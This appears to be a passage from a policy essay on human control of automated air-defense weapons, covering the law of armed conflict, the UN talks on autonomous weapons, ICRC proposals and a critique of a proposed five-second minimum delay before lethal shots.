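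*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials in November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". His memo covers buying and fielding weapons, not who should approve each shot. Still, an official who has to record every refusal has less reason to insist on more testing.

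Some members of Congress want to write the requirement for human control into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, complained to them that the directive leaves "human judgment" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9729, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). Because the bill says "or", automatic firing that a human can veto might satisfy it. Shooting at a missile or a drone isn't intentionally lethal, so the bill would matter mainly for shots at crewed aircraft.

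### What the law of armed conflict requires

An air defense battery protecting a city has to follow the same laws of war as a bomber crew. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States, Israel and Iran aren't parties, but its basic rules bind them as customary law.

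The rule of distinction allows fire only at military targets. An incoming missile is clearly one, but an unidentified aircraft may not be. Near a civil air route, shooting at everything that doesn't send a military code could break the rule, because airliners never send one. The rule protects civilians, not the defender's own pilots, so it covers the two airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020 but not the Tornado. Directive 3000.09 is broader because it is meant to minimize "unintended engagements", which include friendly fire.

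The defender must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and very little is possible in 15 seconds. But the duty also applies to decisions made hours or months earlier, such as how to write a firing rule. Iran, for example, could have closed the airspace over Tehran before it put its air defenses on high alert.

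Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party can't excuse its failure to take precautions by citing a time shortage it deliberately created. This argument wouldn't apply to a crew facing a supersonic missile, because the attacker chose the missile's speed, but it might apply to a military that used automatic fire against slow drones so it could use fewer operators, and then hit a light aircraft.

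Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In air defense, much of that harm comes from falling debris. Suppose wreckage from an intercept over a town has a 5 percent chance of killing someone. If the missile is heading for an empty field, intercepting it creates that risk for almost no benefit. If it is heading for an apartment block where it would kill ten people on average, intercepting it prevents far more harm than it causes. Few lawyers would call an intercept unlawful in the second case, though they can argue about whether saving civilians is a "military" advantage.

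Software can make part of this comparison, as Iron Dome does when it does not fire at rockets headed for open ground. Predicting where debris from an interception will fall is harder, because that depends on how the target breaks up and whether its warhead explodes.

### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

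An expert group working under the convention adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that more than 70 countries had by then said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A UN resolution supporting international controls received votes in favor from 163 countries on October 29 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

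The conference that followed in November agreed to much less. Its president told AFP that the parties would "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, because some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. At the end of 2026 there is no treaty, and the parties have not agreed that the eventual rules will be binding.

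The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft that the group later revised, covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set the target's parameters or if it only destroys objects. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special would therefore count, but a system that waits for approval of each shot would not. The draft does not exempt air defense, though it allows for excluding some kinds of systems later.

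It also does not ban automatic defense. Countries should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. A ship's gun with a range of a few kilometers and 20 seconds' worth of ammunition already meets most of these conditions. Interceptors that orbit the Earth would be much harder to confine to an area.

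### How much to restrict defensive systems

Countries that already have the technology for autonomous weapons, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept binding limits on it, according to The New Indian Express. In a 2019 working paper for the talks, Russia opposed putting existing highly automated systems in a special category that needed immediate restrictions. It argued that automation lets these systems work effectively and accurately in fast-moving combat.

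Requiring human approval for every shot would disable some defenses against the fastest weapons. But a general exemption for defensive systems would also cover automatic fire at slow drones, and would have covered Patriot's automatic mode in 2003.

*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. By contrast, a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target only while it carries them, and it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft dropped it.

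Most air defense would meet the ICRC's condition, because missiles, shells, attack drones and fighters are all military by nature. But limiting the permitted targets doesn't help when a crew or computer mistakes something else for one. The crew of *Vincennes* thought it was shooting at an F-14, which the condition would allow.

Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on how long, how widely and in what situations autonomous weapons operate, such as using them only where no civilians are present. A warship on the open sea could often meet that condition, but a battery in Kyiv could not. Governments that applied it literally would rule out automatic fire where civilians most need protection from missiles.

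Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, international relations scholars, think air defense has lowered the standard of human control. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they examined 28 air defense systems and several well-known failures. They argue that militaries added automation over decades with little public debate, until it seemed normal for an operator to do little more than confirm or cancel what the computer proposed. Governments may then accept the same minimal role for operators of other weapons. In their view, operators have real control only if they understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around them and can question the result.

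Patriot's history up to 2003 fits this account well. But human control has not declined steadily. The Army and the Air Force restored some of it after the shootdowns, and a person still certifies targets for the land-based C-RAM.

It is harder to test whether the lower standard has spread to other weapons. The UN draft gives Bode and Watts some support, because it asks for "context-appropriate" human judgment and control rather than the "meaningful" control that campaigners have long asked for. A government could easily argue that a brief chance to veto a shot is appropriate in air defense.

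### A five-second minimum

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. She imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer who can read the computer's 94 percent confidence score that a boat is hostile but has no time to ask about the other 6 percent. In April 2026, ARI asked Congress to make the five-second minimum law.

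Viteznik bases the number on three kinds of evidence. Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and gain little after seven. Research on identifying targets in combat found that operators did significantly worse when position updates came about ten seconds late, and she treats ten seconds as an upper limit. She also cites the Tornado shootdown, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds.

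This is weak support for a five-second minimum in particular. Drivers do a different job from air defense operators. An update that comes ten seconds late leaves an operator looking at old data, so its effects are little evidence of what ten more seconds with fresh data would do. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide on the Tornado, far more than the proposed minimum. Viteznik herself says the case doesn't prove that five seconds would have prevented the shootdown.

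Her rule has large exemptions. Commanders could waive it when necessary, and it wouldn't apply to systems that stop incoming projectiles. The clearest case is active protection, such as Israel's Trophy, which destroys rockets fired at a tank. A rocket moving at 250 meters per second covers 100 meters in 0.4 seconds, so nobody could approve the interception in time.

Viteznik also exempts C-RAM because, she says, physics sets its timing. But an operator in the mortar examples has 10 to 28 seconds, and the Army uses that time to have someone certify the target. Her exemption for "other inbound intercepts" would presumably also cover a land-attack cruise missile. The crew in the earlier example has 147 seconds if it takes only a single shot, and could wait five seconds and still take all five possible shots.

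A more serious problem is that the exemption depends on identifying the target correctly. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and *Gettysburg* misidentified a Super Hornet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Both aircraft would have counted as incoming projectiles, so the five-second rule wouldn't have applied to either. Congress could reduce this problem by exempting a shot only when too little time remains to follow the rule, regardless of how the target is classified, which would have brought the Tornado under the rule.

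Even where the rule applies, the operator may not get five seconds per target. If ten tracks appear together, the five seconds can run for all of them at once, which leaves half a second for each. The proposal as worded also requires only that the time pass, so a system could show a countdown and fire automatically at zero unless the operator vetoed it. In its letter to Congress, ARI calls for a stricter standard, under which an operator approves each target with enough time and information for "genuine judgment".

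Viteznik accepts that a delay could put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia fires without one. This risk is one reason for the waivers. Commanders would be most likely to use them in a large raid, when operators have the least time to catch a mistake.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that military AI should be judged by how much control people keep over the whole process rather than by whether a person is in the loop. By that standard, a crew that has set narrow firing rules and has working IFF may have more control in automatic mode than a tired crew that presses a button after five seconds.

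To measure how often crews stop mistaken shots, the Pentagon could hide friendly aircraft among simulated missiles and give crews only as much time as they would have in combat. Directive 3000.09 already calls for realistic testing and trained operators, but it doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that crews must catch.
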